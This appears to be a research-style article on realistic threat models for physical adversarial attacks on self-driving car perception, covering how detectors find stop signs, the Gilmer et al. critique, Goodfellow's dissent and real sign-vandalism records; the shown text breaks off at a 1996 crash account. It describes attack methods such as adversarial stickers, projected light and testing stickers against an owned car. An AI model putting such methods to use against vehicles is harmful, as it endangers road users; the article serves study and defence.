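# Realistic threat models for physical attacks on the perception of self-driving cars

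## How a self-driving car perceives a stop sign

A self-driving car steers according to how its software interprets data from its sensors. Most of that software has learned from large collections of examples to recognize vehicles, people, lane markings and signs. A physical attack on the car's perception is a deliberate change to something outside the vehicle, such as a sign, the road surface or the light falling on them, meant to make the software err without touching the car's computers. Since 2017 researchers have shown that stickers on a stop sign can make an image-recognition model misread it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) countered that an attacker could get the same result more easily by knocking the sign over. Assessing that objection requires knowing how the car detects a stop sign and decides to brake.

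### From the camera frame to the brakes

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving software, divides the software's learned parts into four main groups. Perception extracts objects from the sensor data, localization works out where the car is, prediction estimates where other road users are heading, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. A controller then turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

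Perception of a stop sign begins with a camera frame, a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for the strength of red, green and blue. The sign fills a small patch of this grid. Its width in the frame is inversely proportional to its distance, so it covers about twenty times as much area at 10 metres as at 45 metres.

Software can either classify an object in a camera frame or detect it, and the early literature on attacks did not always distinguish the two. A classifier takes a picture already cropped around one object and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as stop sign, yield sign or speed limit. A detector takes the whole frame and has to find the objects as well as label them. It returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score, and the software discards any box whose score falls below a threshold. A classifier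 can only get the label wrong, but a detector can also miss a sign or report one that isn't there. Researchers call an attack that makes a detector miss a real object a hiding attack, and one that makes it report a nonexistent object an appearing attack. Shen and colleagues left work on general image classification out of their survey because representative driving systems do not use it. For the same reason, a result on cropped pictures is weak evidence of how an attack would affect a car.

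The distance at which a detector first finds a stop sign affects whether the car can stop in time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed an unaltered roadside stop sign from the line a car would drive and counted the frames in which four detectors found it. YOLO v2, an older model, found the sign in every frame within 10 metres, in 71.3 per cent of frames between 10 and 15 metres, in 31.3 per cent between 15 and 20 metres, and in none beyond that. Its successor, YOLO v3, still found the sign in every frame at 15 to 20 metres. Both are one-stage detectors, which locate and label objects in a single pass. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may hold an object and then label each region, which is usually more accurate but slower. Wang and colleagues put the braking distance from 30 miles an hour at about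 15 metres, so a car using YOLO v2 at that speed has to start braking based on detections from 15 to 20 metres away, where the model misses the sign in about two-thirds of frames.

A tracker makes up for such gaps. It uses the sign's position in earlier frames to predict where the box should appear in the next one, pairs the prediction with the nearest new detection, and corrects its estimate with a weighted average of the two. Wang and colleagues used the Kalman filter, a standard method for setting the weights. Trackers commonly wait for several detections before they accept a new object, and then keep it through several misses before they drop it. At 30 miles an hour a car covers 13.4 metres a second. If its camera takes 30 frames a second, the car moves 45 centimetres from one frame to the next and spends about 11 frames between 20 and 15 metres from the sign. A detection rate of 31.3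 per cent yields three or four detections in that stretch. In the simulation that Wang and colleagues ran, the car stopped for an unaltered sign in every run at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, both with YOLO v2 and with the better detectors. But the simulation dropped detections at random, and real misses are often consecutive, as when a branch hides a sign for half a second, so the result probably overstates how well the tracker works a little.

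Many cars also carry a map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's high-definition map as both another input alongside the sensors and a kind of memory. The map frees the onboard computer to work on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. Tesla relies on its map less. According to *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* in the Model Y manual, the feature works mainly from the forward cameras, and satellite positioning and map data make it more accurate. The manual warns that even the latest map omits some signs, so the car may ignore an intersection that a tree or a large vehicle hides from the cameras. But where a road ends in a T-junction without a sign, the manual says the car will stop if the map shows the junction. A map entry can therefore stand in for a sign that the cameras miss, provided somebody has recorded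 the junction and the software gives the entry enough weight.

The planner treats the tracked sign, and any map entry, as a place where the car must stop, and plans a speed that falls to zero at the stop line. The controller compares the car's actual speed with the planned speed many times a second and adjusts the brakes. The Model Y's screen shows the plan as a red line across the road; when there is no red line, the car does not slow down. In the set-up that Wang and colleagues modelled, the stop line leaves the camera's view when it is about 4 metres ahead of the car, so the car uses the line's stored position for the last part of the braking.

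Not every car works in such separate steps. Companies increasingly use "end-to-end" networks, which turn camera images directly into driving commands, although Shen and colleagues found in 2022 that industry overwhelmingly used the modular design and that end-to-end networks served only for demonstrations. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, sees risks in competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems. He is not a neutral source, and Waymo has itself merged many small models into a few large ones. Waymo keeps a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, but does not explain how that layer would account for a stop sign that perception had missed. A pure end-to-end network may not produce a box around the sign for an engineer to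 inspect, but it still has to register the sign, retain it and brake in time.

### Driver assistance and driverless service

The consequences of a missed stop sign depend on whether a person is watching the road. The industry uses a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers with six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. At level 3, the driver can look away until the system asks for help. Level 4 cars, such as driverless taxis, need no driver within set limits, for example a mapped part of one city. Level 5 cars would have no such limits.

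Tesla offers both supervised and driverless cars. Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* states that these features for private owners require active supervision and do not make the car autonomous. The Model Y manual leaves the driver to decide whether to stop at an intersection, and warns that the car may also slow down for a sign that does not exist. An attentive driver can therefore still correct the detector's error. Tesla put the driverless Cybercab into service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026), it has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody in the car can correct such an error. Passengers have a stop button, but it makes the car pull over only once it is safe to do so, so it is of little help 15 metres before a stop line.

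The two companies also disagree about sensors. Tesla's cars, both assisted and driverless, depend on cameras. According to *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and dropped ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its production cars have no lidar. Lidar measures the distance and shape of objects, even in the dark, by timing the return of laser pulses. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars, with overlapping views out to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). When Waymo (2026) announced in February that it was starting fully autonomous operation with this system, it argued that lidar and radar provide redundancy when a camera's view is limited. SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* notes that lidar has limits too, because rain, snow, fog and dust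 scatter its pulses.

This redundancy is weaker for stop signs than the number of sensors suggests. Lidar can register a flat plate on a pole, and radar can measure the distance to a large metal object, but Waymo uses the cameras to read signs. Lidar can still detect a pedestrian whom the cameras miss, whereas the car's best independent check on a misread sign is probably the map.

Both kinds of driverless car now cover long distances. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026, according to SlashGear. Tesla claims more than 10 million miles for its robotaxis, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this figure may include supervised driving.

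### Adversarial examples

The weakness that sticker attacks exploit first appeared in ordinary photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and computed a small change to each that made the network return a wrong label they had chosen. The changes were hardly visible to a person. In one set, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average change (root mean square over all pixel values) was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255.

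Random noise has almost no effect on an image classifier when it is the same size as changes designed to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to pictures of handwritten digits so strong that people could barely read them, and the classifier still identified 51 per cent correctly. Designed changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. For example, a color picture of 100 by 100 pixels holds 30,000 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and sums the products to get a score, and an attacker changes every number by 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who knows the weights can give each change the same sign as its weight, so that all 30,000 contributions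 add up and the score moves by 9. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.05.

Later work mostly puts the search for such changes in one form. Let x be the original picture, y its correct label and d the change, that is, one number to add to each pixel value. The loss L measures how badly the model does. In a common version it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: about 0.01 when that probability is 99 per cent, and 4.6 when it is 1 per cent. The attacker looks for the d that solves

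maximise L(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ < ε.

The norm ‖d‖ is a single number that measures the size of the change, and ε is its upper limit. Usually, a program calculates whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, moves each value a small step in the direction that raises it, cuts the change back if it exceeds ε, and repeats. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produced it.

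The norm determines which changes the limit permits. Suppose ‖d‖ is the largest change to any single value, and the limit is 8 steps out of 255. A pixel in the red field of a stop sign might have red, green and blue values of 190, 30 and 40. The attacker may then set the red value anywhere from 182 to 198, the green from 22 to 38, and the blue from 32 to 48. A driver would see the same red. A white sticker would raise all three values to 255, changing them by 65, 225 and 215, so this limit rules out even the smallest sticker. Norms that instead count the changed values, or add up the squares of all the changes, may permit a small sticker.

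Whether a visible sticker counts as an adversarial example depends partly on the definition. The US standards body NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as similar to an original input by some measure of distance. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a broader definition from Goodfellow, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, however large the change and whether or not there was an original. The broader definition is more useful for roads. Someone who tampers with a sign has no reason to respect a limit on pixel values, and cannot set those values directly because they also depend on the camera, the daylight and the viewing angle.

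### Attackers, accidents and the road

The search procedure requires the attacker to compute the loss, and therefore to have access to the model. NIST calls this a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST regards white-box tests mainly as a way to examine the worst case, and black-box attacks as the most practical. Carmakers do not normally publish their networks, but anyone who owns a suitable car can in effect query one, though slowly and expensively, by driving past a sign and watching the display.

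An attacker without access to the target can also design an adversarial example on another model and hope that it transfers, or fools the target too. Szegedy and colleagues discovered both adversarial examples and their transfer. In their tests on handwritten digits, changes designed for one model caused errors in another at rates from 2 to 87 per cent, depending on the pair of models. An attacker therefore can't count on transfer without testing it.

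A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows, can do and must avoid. For a stop sign, the attacker might be a person who wants cars to run through one particular intersection, knows nothing about their software, can spend ten minutes at the sign with a ladder, and would rather not attract attention. The attacker's action space is the set of changes this person is able and willing to make, which includes putting stickers or paint on the sign, covering it with a bag, and unbolting it with a spanner.

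Perception also fails without attackers. The simplest cause is occlusion, where something blocks the sensor's view of part or all of an object, like the tree and the large vehicle in Tesla's warning. Another cause is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input that was rare or absent in the training data. Waymo mentions a police officer directing traffic by hand at the site of a collision. A sign may also be missing altogether. The detector is then correct to return no box, but the car may still drive into cross traffic.

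Shen and colleagues identify two gaps that make it hard to tell when a perception error becomes a danger on the road. The first is between what an attacker can do in the street and the pixel changes that reach the model. The second is between the model's error and the car's behaviour, and because of it researchers need two measures. Component-level success is the share of camera frames in which the attacked model errs, and system-level success is the share of runs in which the whole car, or its sign display, does the wrong thing. A detector that misses a sign at 40 metres and finds it at 25 has erred in dozens of frames, but a car at 30 miles an hour still stops at the line. If the detector keeps missing the sign until the car can no longer stop, and neither map data nor a driver makes the car brake in time, the car runs the sign and may hit someone crossing.

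## Gilmer's argument for realistic threat models

Papers that propose defences against adversarial examples often use the stop sign as their motivating case. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues examined whether such defences address a realistic threat, and concluded that most address an abstract game unconnected to any specific security problem. Four of the five authors, including Ian Goodfellow, worked at Google, and the fifth, Ryan Adams, at Princeton. Goodfellow had co-written both of the early papers on adversarial examples, so the criticism came partly from inside the field. Gilmer and colleagues criticised well over fifty papers that present resistance to small input changes as a gain in security. They did not object to studying small changes as basic research, and they exempted some older work on spam and malware because it started from what real attackers do.

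### Questions about the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues want every security claim to state what the attacker is trying to achieve. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. They also ask whether the attacker could reach the same goal more easily without causing a labelling error, which matters a good deal for road signs. If so, research on adversarial examples may not address what is important about that system's security.

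The claim should also state what the attacker knows. Access can fall between white-box and black-box, depending on how many inputs an attacker can try before somebody intervenes. For example, a social media company might ban a user after one prohibited picture.

The order in which the attacker and defender act also matters. If the attacker settles on a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. Defence papers generally assume the reverse, that the model is finished first and must withstand any attack chosen afterwards. Self-driving cars fall between these two cases, because a carmaker that learns of an adversarial sticker can retrain its detector, but only after some cars have encountered it.

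Most of the paper's argument depends on the attacker's action space and on whether the attacker chooses the starting point. Gilmer et al. distinguish five cases. Researchers in the field use "perturbation" to mean a change to an existing input, and in this paper the attacker did not choose that input.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so slightly that a person cannot tell it from the original | None found |
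| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops or refilms a pay-per-view boxing match to evade copyright software, and the viewers put up with it |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor walks past face-recognition cameras in a disguise that the guards do not notice |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that still delivers a certain content or function | A spam email has to carry its advertisement, and malware has to run |
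| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

In any of these cases, the attacker may also be limited to changes they can carry out in the physical world. An attacker who only wants cars to crash at an intersection is close to the unconstrained case, since almost any alteration of the sign or its surroundings will do. One who also needs to avoid raising suspicion among passers-by has to produce a non-suspicious input, but can still make large, visible changes if they look like ordinary graffiti or wear.

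### What the standard rules leave out

Nearly all the defence papers in the survey followed the same rules. The attacker receives a random picture and may change it by no more than a small amount ε, measured by a norm. The usual score is

E[ 1( f(x + d) ≠ y ) ],

where x is the original picture, y its correct label, d the worst change that the attack finds within the limit, and f(x + d) the model's answer. The term 1(…) equals 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, and E is the average over pictures. If the attack finds a harmful change for 300 of 1,000 pictures, the score is 0.3. The search looks for the worst change, but the starting pictures are random, so the score does not describe an attacker who can pick the most vulnerable picture.

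Gilmer and colleagues had two complaints about this score, apart from the question of who would attack in such a way. The first was that norms are a poor guide to what people see. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes its appearance but usually produces a large norm, while two pictures at the same distance from an original can look completely different. The second was that the score is hard to measure. Finding the worst change exactly is NP-hard, so researchers have to rely on approximate searches, and a weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is. By 2018 three follow-up papers had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than first reported.

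Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed a defence that had survived many attempts to break it. It protected a model that reads handwritten digits, as long as no pixel value changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues dropped that limit and required only that the digit remain legible. When they altered the background but left alone every pixel within a distance of 2 from a bright stroke, the model misread every digit. They also drew a single line across each picture at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Although digits are very different from road scenes, a random line resembles a scratch on a sign more closely than a pattern of tiny pixel changes does. The defence against tiny changes did not protect the model from these lines.

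The five authors then looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. In many cases a less visible change would help the attacker but wouldn't be necessary. Their search doesn't prove that no example exists, and they limited the statement to the time of writing. The examples offered in defence papers were weak. Researchers had suggested that a driver might design an adversarial number plate to avoid speeding tickets, but people can review the photographs, so a driver would prefer to obscure the plate from both the software and the reviewer. An intruder facing cameras and a guard would do better with a good disguise than with patterned glasses that fool only the cameras.

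### The stop-sign argument, step by step

The passage on stop signs is only a few paragraphs long and includes a photograph of a sign lying on the ground.

1. The attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at an intersection with a stop sign.
2. That goal does not require a small change. The attacker can do almost anything to the sign or the area around it.
3. Covering the sign with a picture of another sign, putting a bag over it or knocking it over takes less effort than designing a sticker, and no knowledge of machine learning.
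4. A fallen sign works against every detector, in any light and from any angle, whereas a designed sticker may not transfer to the model in the car.
5. An attacker with this goal would therefore choose the cruder method, and a detector that resists small changes would not stop it.
6. Wind also blows signs over, some intersections lack a sign they should have, and even the best detectors miss some ordinary signs.
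7. The car must therefore deal safely with a sign that it does not detect, whether or not anybody has attacked it.

Gilmer and colleagues added that they saw no obvious attraction in a detector that resists imperceptible changes but makes more errors on unaltered signs.

The argument's two conclusions are independent. The conclusion about which method an attacker would choose holds only for an attacker with the stated goal. The conclusion about the car holds even if nobody ever touches a sign, because weather and traffic accidents already remove some signs.

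According to the photograph's caption, knocking the sign over would be "100% successful" in "tricking" the model. The caption's quotation marks around "tricking" are appropriate because a detector that reports no stop sign when the sign is face down in the grass is correct. Any failure comes later, when the planner treats the absence of a sign as giving the car priority. A car with a map entry for the sign may still stop, so the 100% figure applies to camera detection, not to system-level success.

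That map entry would help just as much against a sticker that hides the sign. In both cases the planner receives no box from the detector and has no way to distinguish a fallen sign from a hidden one. This is the best reason to think that a car built to cope with fallen signs would also withstand many deliberate attacks, though not all. In one experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), the sticker study that Gilmer and colleagues criticize, a classifier labelled an altered stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80 per cent of the stationary tests. A false speed limit that the planner acts on is worse than no instruction. Gilmer and colleagues mention an example of this problem that involves no attacker, in which pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them.

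The word "must" in the last step expresses a requirement for designers, and the 2018 paper contains no test of whether any car meets it.

### The test-set attack

The remark about detectors that make more errors on ordinary signs rests on a general argument. Researchers estimate a model's error rate on a test set, which is a collection of pictures kept out of its training. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get an ordinary picture wrong. An attacker who is free to choose the pictures can keep submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong, so any model with an error rate above zero is vulnerable.

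An attacker who tries unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong needs on average 1/r attempts, where r is the error rate. A defence that raises this rate from 2 to 4 per cent therefore cuts the average from 50 attempts to 25, even if it makes it much harder to cause errors with small designed changes. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences increased the error on unaltered pictures, which by this measure made the defended models less secure than undefended ones.

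They used *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that detects whether a picture shows a hot dog, to illustrate how little skill such an attack takes. Twitter users, presumably with no training in machine learning, had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

The equivalent on the road would be to search a town for a stop sign that a certain car already fails to detect, perhaps because the sign has faded or stands at an odd angle. This would suit an attacker who doesn't care which intersection it is, but it's much less useful to one who has a specific intersection in mind and so can't choose the sign. That attacker can tell little from the car's ordinary error rate about how easily a sticker would work.

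### Goodfellow's dissent and the 7.1 per cent threshold

Goodfellow disagreed with this part of the paper, and his co-authors printed his disagreement in a separate section. In his view, test sets do not reflect the conditions in which a model will operate, and the total number of possible inputs on which it errs is a poor measure of security. Security depends instead, he argued, on whether an attacker can easily find the errors, whether several models share them, and whether they can be repeated. Inputs altered by design produce errors with these properties, even though such inputs are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. He thought it too optimistic in most cases to assume that no attacker will ever appear, and too pessimistic to assume that one is always present.

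Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, developed the point about repetition. Suppose an attacker may submit 10,000 pictures to a classifier with an error rate of 2 per cent. The attacker tries ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then submits that picture another 9,950 times. Counting the first failure, the classifier gets 9,951 of the 10,000 wrong, or 99.51 per cent. Better training does not solve this. To keep the error under such an attack to 5 per cent, the ordinary error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and even then the attacker would succeed if the model stayed in use long enough. Goodfellow recommended research into models that keep changing after deployment, so that a picture that fools the model once may not fool it again.

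A sign is a repeated input in this sense. Every car with the same software passes the same sign, and if one misses it at noon on a clear day, the next probably will too. This makes both stickers and fallen signs more dangerous than would be expected from the detector's average error rate. Goodfellow also showed that the opportunity to practise matters. An intruder who has to test patterned glasses at a guarded door risks arrest with every failure, but one who can buy the same face-recognition system can test them at home. Likewise, anyone who buys a car can test stickers against it on private land, but they can't do this with a driverless taxi whose operator sells no vehicles.

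Gilmer's 2018 paper reproduced a graph from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) to show how one might weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack. The defence in that graph trains a model on pairs of pictures, an original and a deliberately altered copy, and penalizes the model when its scores for the two differ. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the defended model labelled 27.9 per cent of pictures correctly under white-box attack, compared with 0.7 per cent for an undefended model. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72 per cent, slightly below the undefended model's.

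Let p be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. The defence pays when

p × 27.9 + (1 − p) × 72 > p × 0.7 + (1 − p) × A,

where A is the undefended model's accuracy on unaltered pictures. According to the graph, the two sides are equal at p = 7.1 per cent, which implies that A is about 74 per cent. The defence gives up about 2 points on ordinary pictures and gains about 27 on attacked ones, so it is worth having only if at least one input in 14 is an attack. The graph also contained a model with ordinary adversarial training, which means training on designed changes without the pairing. There was no value of p at which that model was the best choice.

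The 7.1 per cent threshold doesn't apply directly to stop signs, because it comes from photographs of dogs, furniture and the like. The same method can be used for signs, but the result depends heavily on how much harm each error does. The graph gives every error the same weight. If an error under attack did a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, because the attacker had chosen a busy intersection, the threshold would drop to about 0.08 per cent, or one input in 1,300. Even that would be a lot of tampering for any road network.

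In the same month as the 2018 paper, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) challenged the numbers behind the graph by attacking the publicly released version of the defence with a longer search. It allowed the attack up to 1,000 steps, whereas Kannan and colleagues had allowed at most 10. Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, and the attacker obtained the chosen wrong label 98.6 per cent of the time. The designers of the defence acknowledged the result but replied that their own figures came from different models, which they had not released. If 0.6 per cent is right for those models too, the defence does not improve accuracy under attack and lowers it by 2 points otherwise, so it is not worth using at any value of p. This supports the 2018 paper's warning about unreliable measurements, which also applies to the paper's own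 graph.

### What a sticker can do that a fallen sign cannot

The claim that an attacker would knock the sign over assumes that the attacker only wants crashes. A fallen stop sign endangers every driver who doesn't know the intersection, but human drivers can still read a sign with stickers on it, so only the automated cars drive through. Stickers would therefore suit somebody who wants to discredit one company, or who has a grudge against driverless taxis but doesn't want to endanger the neighbours.

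A sticker may also stay up longer than a fallen sign stays down, because drivers report the fallen sign and a road crew puts it back. Gilmer and colleagues concede in general terms that a less noticeable attack may remain usable for longer and be easier to deny. The difference could be large. If 20 vulnerable cars pass a sign each day, a sign that is down for one day affects at most 20 cars. A sticker that stays up for three months affects about 180, even if it makes only one car in ten run the sign.

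These figures are invented, and they ignore what happens after the first few failures. *SLAP* (2020), which attacks signs by projecting light onto them, points out that a sticker works on every passing car and that passengers would become suspicious when their cars failed to stop. It uses a projector instead because the attacker can switch it on for one chosen vehicle. A taxi company would presumably also notice if several of its cars ran the same sign within a week. A sticker that works well is therefore likely to be discovered, while one that works only occasionally may last but does less damage.

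It is also unclear whether an attacker could more easily deny putting stickers on a sign than knocking it down. The wind or a careless lorry driver could have knocked the sign down. Black and white rectangles might pass for vandalism, but they look planned once an investigator shows that their arrangement fools a particular detector.

So a sticker is the better tool for some attackers, and the paper's claim about preference is too broad if it is meant to cover everyone who might tamper with a sign. But none of these attackers has to follow the standard rules. They need a sign that human drivers still obey and that nobody bothers to report, which is the non-suspicious case in the taxonomy. That case allows large stickers, dirt and faded paint, all far outside the limits on pixel values that the defence papers had assumed. The objection therefore gives researchers a reason to study stickers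 on signs, but not a reason for carmakers to buy a defence against changes that nobody can see.

### Replies and later practice

The most considered reply came in February 2019 from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences whose authors again included Goodfellow. They agreed with much of the criticism, writing that a limit on the norm is "highly limited" and does not perfectly match real threats. They gave the misread road sign as an example of an attack, but added in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Under their checklist, designers who justify a defence on security grounds should model a realistic adversary and report accuracy on unaltered inputs. They thought that any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting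 errors are not too serious.

Carlini and colleagues nevertheless defended work under the standard rules as a useful exercise. They argued that a model that resists small changes may still fail against a realistic attacker, but one that cannot resist them will almost certainly fail. This is convincing when the realistic attacker can do everything the restricted one can and more, as when someone uploads a picture to a website and can set every pixel. Someone who puts tape on a road sign lacks that control, so failure under the standard rules is weaker evidence of failure against a realistic attacker than they suggest.

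Their other argument concerns accidental failures. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, whereas an opponent who searches for it deliberately may find it. If a capable opponent searches and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that chance will not produce a failure either. Carmakers therefore have a good reason to use adversarial search as a test method. Finding a failure this way is much weaker evidence that one will happen by chance, since an error that takes a thousand steps of optimization to find may never occur on a road by itself.

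Part of the disagreement is over what "realistic" means. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had asked for realistic threat models in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, some months before Gilmer and colleagues did. They meant that a defence should at least assume an attacker who knows the model's design and training method and can send it queries. This follows a principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping a method secret. Gilmer and colleagues were more concerned with what attackers are likely to do, and warned against preparing for an all-knowing opponent while neglecting simple ones. A carmaker needs both views. It has to assume that the details of its detector will leak at some point in the car's life, but not that the next person to damage a sign will have used them.

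*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on how much an attacker could change a picture. Defenders would submit a model that tells birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture that human judges unanimously and clearly recognized as one or the other. A single confident error would defeat the model, and the first model to survive for 90 days would win the main prize. The organizers cited Gilmer and colleagues (2018) for the guess-and-check attack, in which the attacker tries likely pictures. They let the model abstain when it was unsure, provided that it labelled at least 80 per cent of an ordinary set of pictures correctly. Abstaining is harder for a car approaching an intersection, because it still has to choose a speed.

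The criticism soon became common in the research literature. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the usual threat model applies to vision systems in real use, and noted that attackers have other methods besides adversarial examples. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made the same case for security in general. The gradients in the title are the slopes that show an attacker which way to change each pixel value. The paper's evidence was that real attackers use simple tactics against systems with learned components, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposedly real-world attacks. It found that some would not have served a plausible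 attacker's goals. Others were the work of academics without malicious intent, and it was unclear who else would want to carry them out.

Practice has changed less than these statements might suggest. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) still criticised researchers for mostly attacking models in isolation and requiring imperceptible changes, although a real attacker has to defeat a whole system and can make visible changes. Some computer security research has moved toward more realistic threat models. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studied a system in actual use and also considered an attacker who tries random changes instead of computing gradients. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier observation that there is no concrete evidence that a real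 attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. It uses this to argue against expensive defences, much as Gilmer and colleagues had done for images.

Research on road signs has moved only part of the way towards realistic threat models. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) drops the requirement that changes be imperceptible and uses plain black or white stickers that anybody could see. It searches for positions where one or two stickers cause errors on every sign tested, and reports wrong labels with confidence scores of up to 90 per cent. The researchers placed the stickers digitally on Street View photographs to avoid tampering with real signs. The attack targeted LISA-CNN, a stand-alone classifier of American road signs, rather than a driving system with a tracker, map and brakes.

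## What people have done to road signs and driverless cars

Many people have tampered with road signs, and road agencies have counted the stolen, broken and painted ones for decades. Police and newspapers have recorded attacks on driverless cars since 2018. These records offer a rough test of Gilmer's claim that an attacker would choose the easiest method that works.

### Stolen and damaged signs

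The most detailed count comes from five Iowa counties, which logged 3,653 incidents of sign vandalism between late 1983 and 1987. *Engineering Study for Reducing Sign Vandalism* (Harris, 1992) found that vandals targeted stop signs more than any other kind, with 710 incidents. Across all kinds of sign, breakage made up 38 per cent of incidents, theft 34 per cent, gunshots 11 per cent and paint only 2 per cent. If stop signs followed the same pattern, vandals broke or stole about 510 of them and painted about 14.

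The figure for breakage probably includes accidents, because a county engineer who finds a flattened post usually can't tell whether the driver hit it on purpose. In a 1990 survey, over 70 per cent of the Iowa counties that replied said that vehicles running over posts or pulling them out did the most damage, and a few mentioned large farm equipment.

In a 1985 survey of 506 Iowa students, 20 per cent had belonged to a group that took a sign, and 5 per cent to one that painted on a sign. Researchers later telephoned 194 college students, and the main reason these gave for stealing a sign was that they liked what it said and wanted it in their rooms. About a quarter mentioned peer pressure. Neither reason had anything to do with traffic. Cowboy State Daily's *People Steal Wyoming’s Road Signs Because They Think They’re “Cool”* (2024) suggests that the main motive has lasted.

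National totals are much less reliable than these local counts. *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019), from InTrans, a transport institute at Iowa State University, puts the annual cost of sign vandalism in the United States at about $414 million. *Taking the laughs out of sign vandalism* (2014), from the same institute's Go! Magazine, gives just over $50 million for repairs and replacements. InTrans also repeats a belief that vandals damage one in ten Iowa signs each year, about 80 per cent of them on roads with little traffic.

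Wyoming's transport department planned to replace 476 signs after inspecting about a third of those in the north-west of the state, according to its *Sign vandalism costs Wyoming taxpayers, compromises highway safety* (2024). Of these, 53 had been vandalised or destroyed, 55 were missing, and the other 368 had peeled, faded or grown too old. Thieves probably took most of the missing signs, though the department does not say so.

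The risk at a single intersection can be much higher than such averages. A county maintenance supervisor at the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) reported 75 thefts along seven roads in three months. In another Texas county, workers replaced the stop sign at one intersection at least three times in a year, according to Clarendon Live (2022). A car that passes there regularly will eventually arrive when the sign is missing.

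People do put stickers on real signs too. In Moab, Utah, somebody stuck them on traffic signs during a local dispute about noise. Moab Sun News' *commissioners ask that graffiti stop* (2022) quotes a county commissioner's complaint that the stickers made conversations more difficult. A detector might still misread such a sign, but since the stickers were meant for the neighbours, they would be an ordinary hazard of the road and not an attack on the car.

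### The Florida crash of 1996

Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three young men drove into an intersection in Hillsborough County, Florida, without stopping. A lorry with the right of way hit their car from the side and killed all three. Investigators found the stop sign on the ground nearby.

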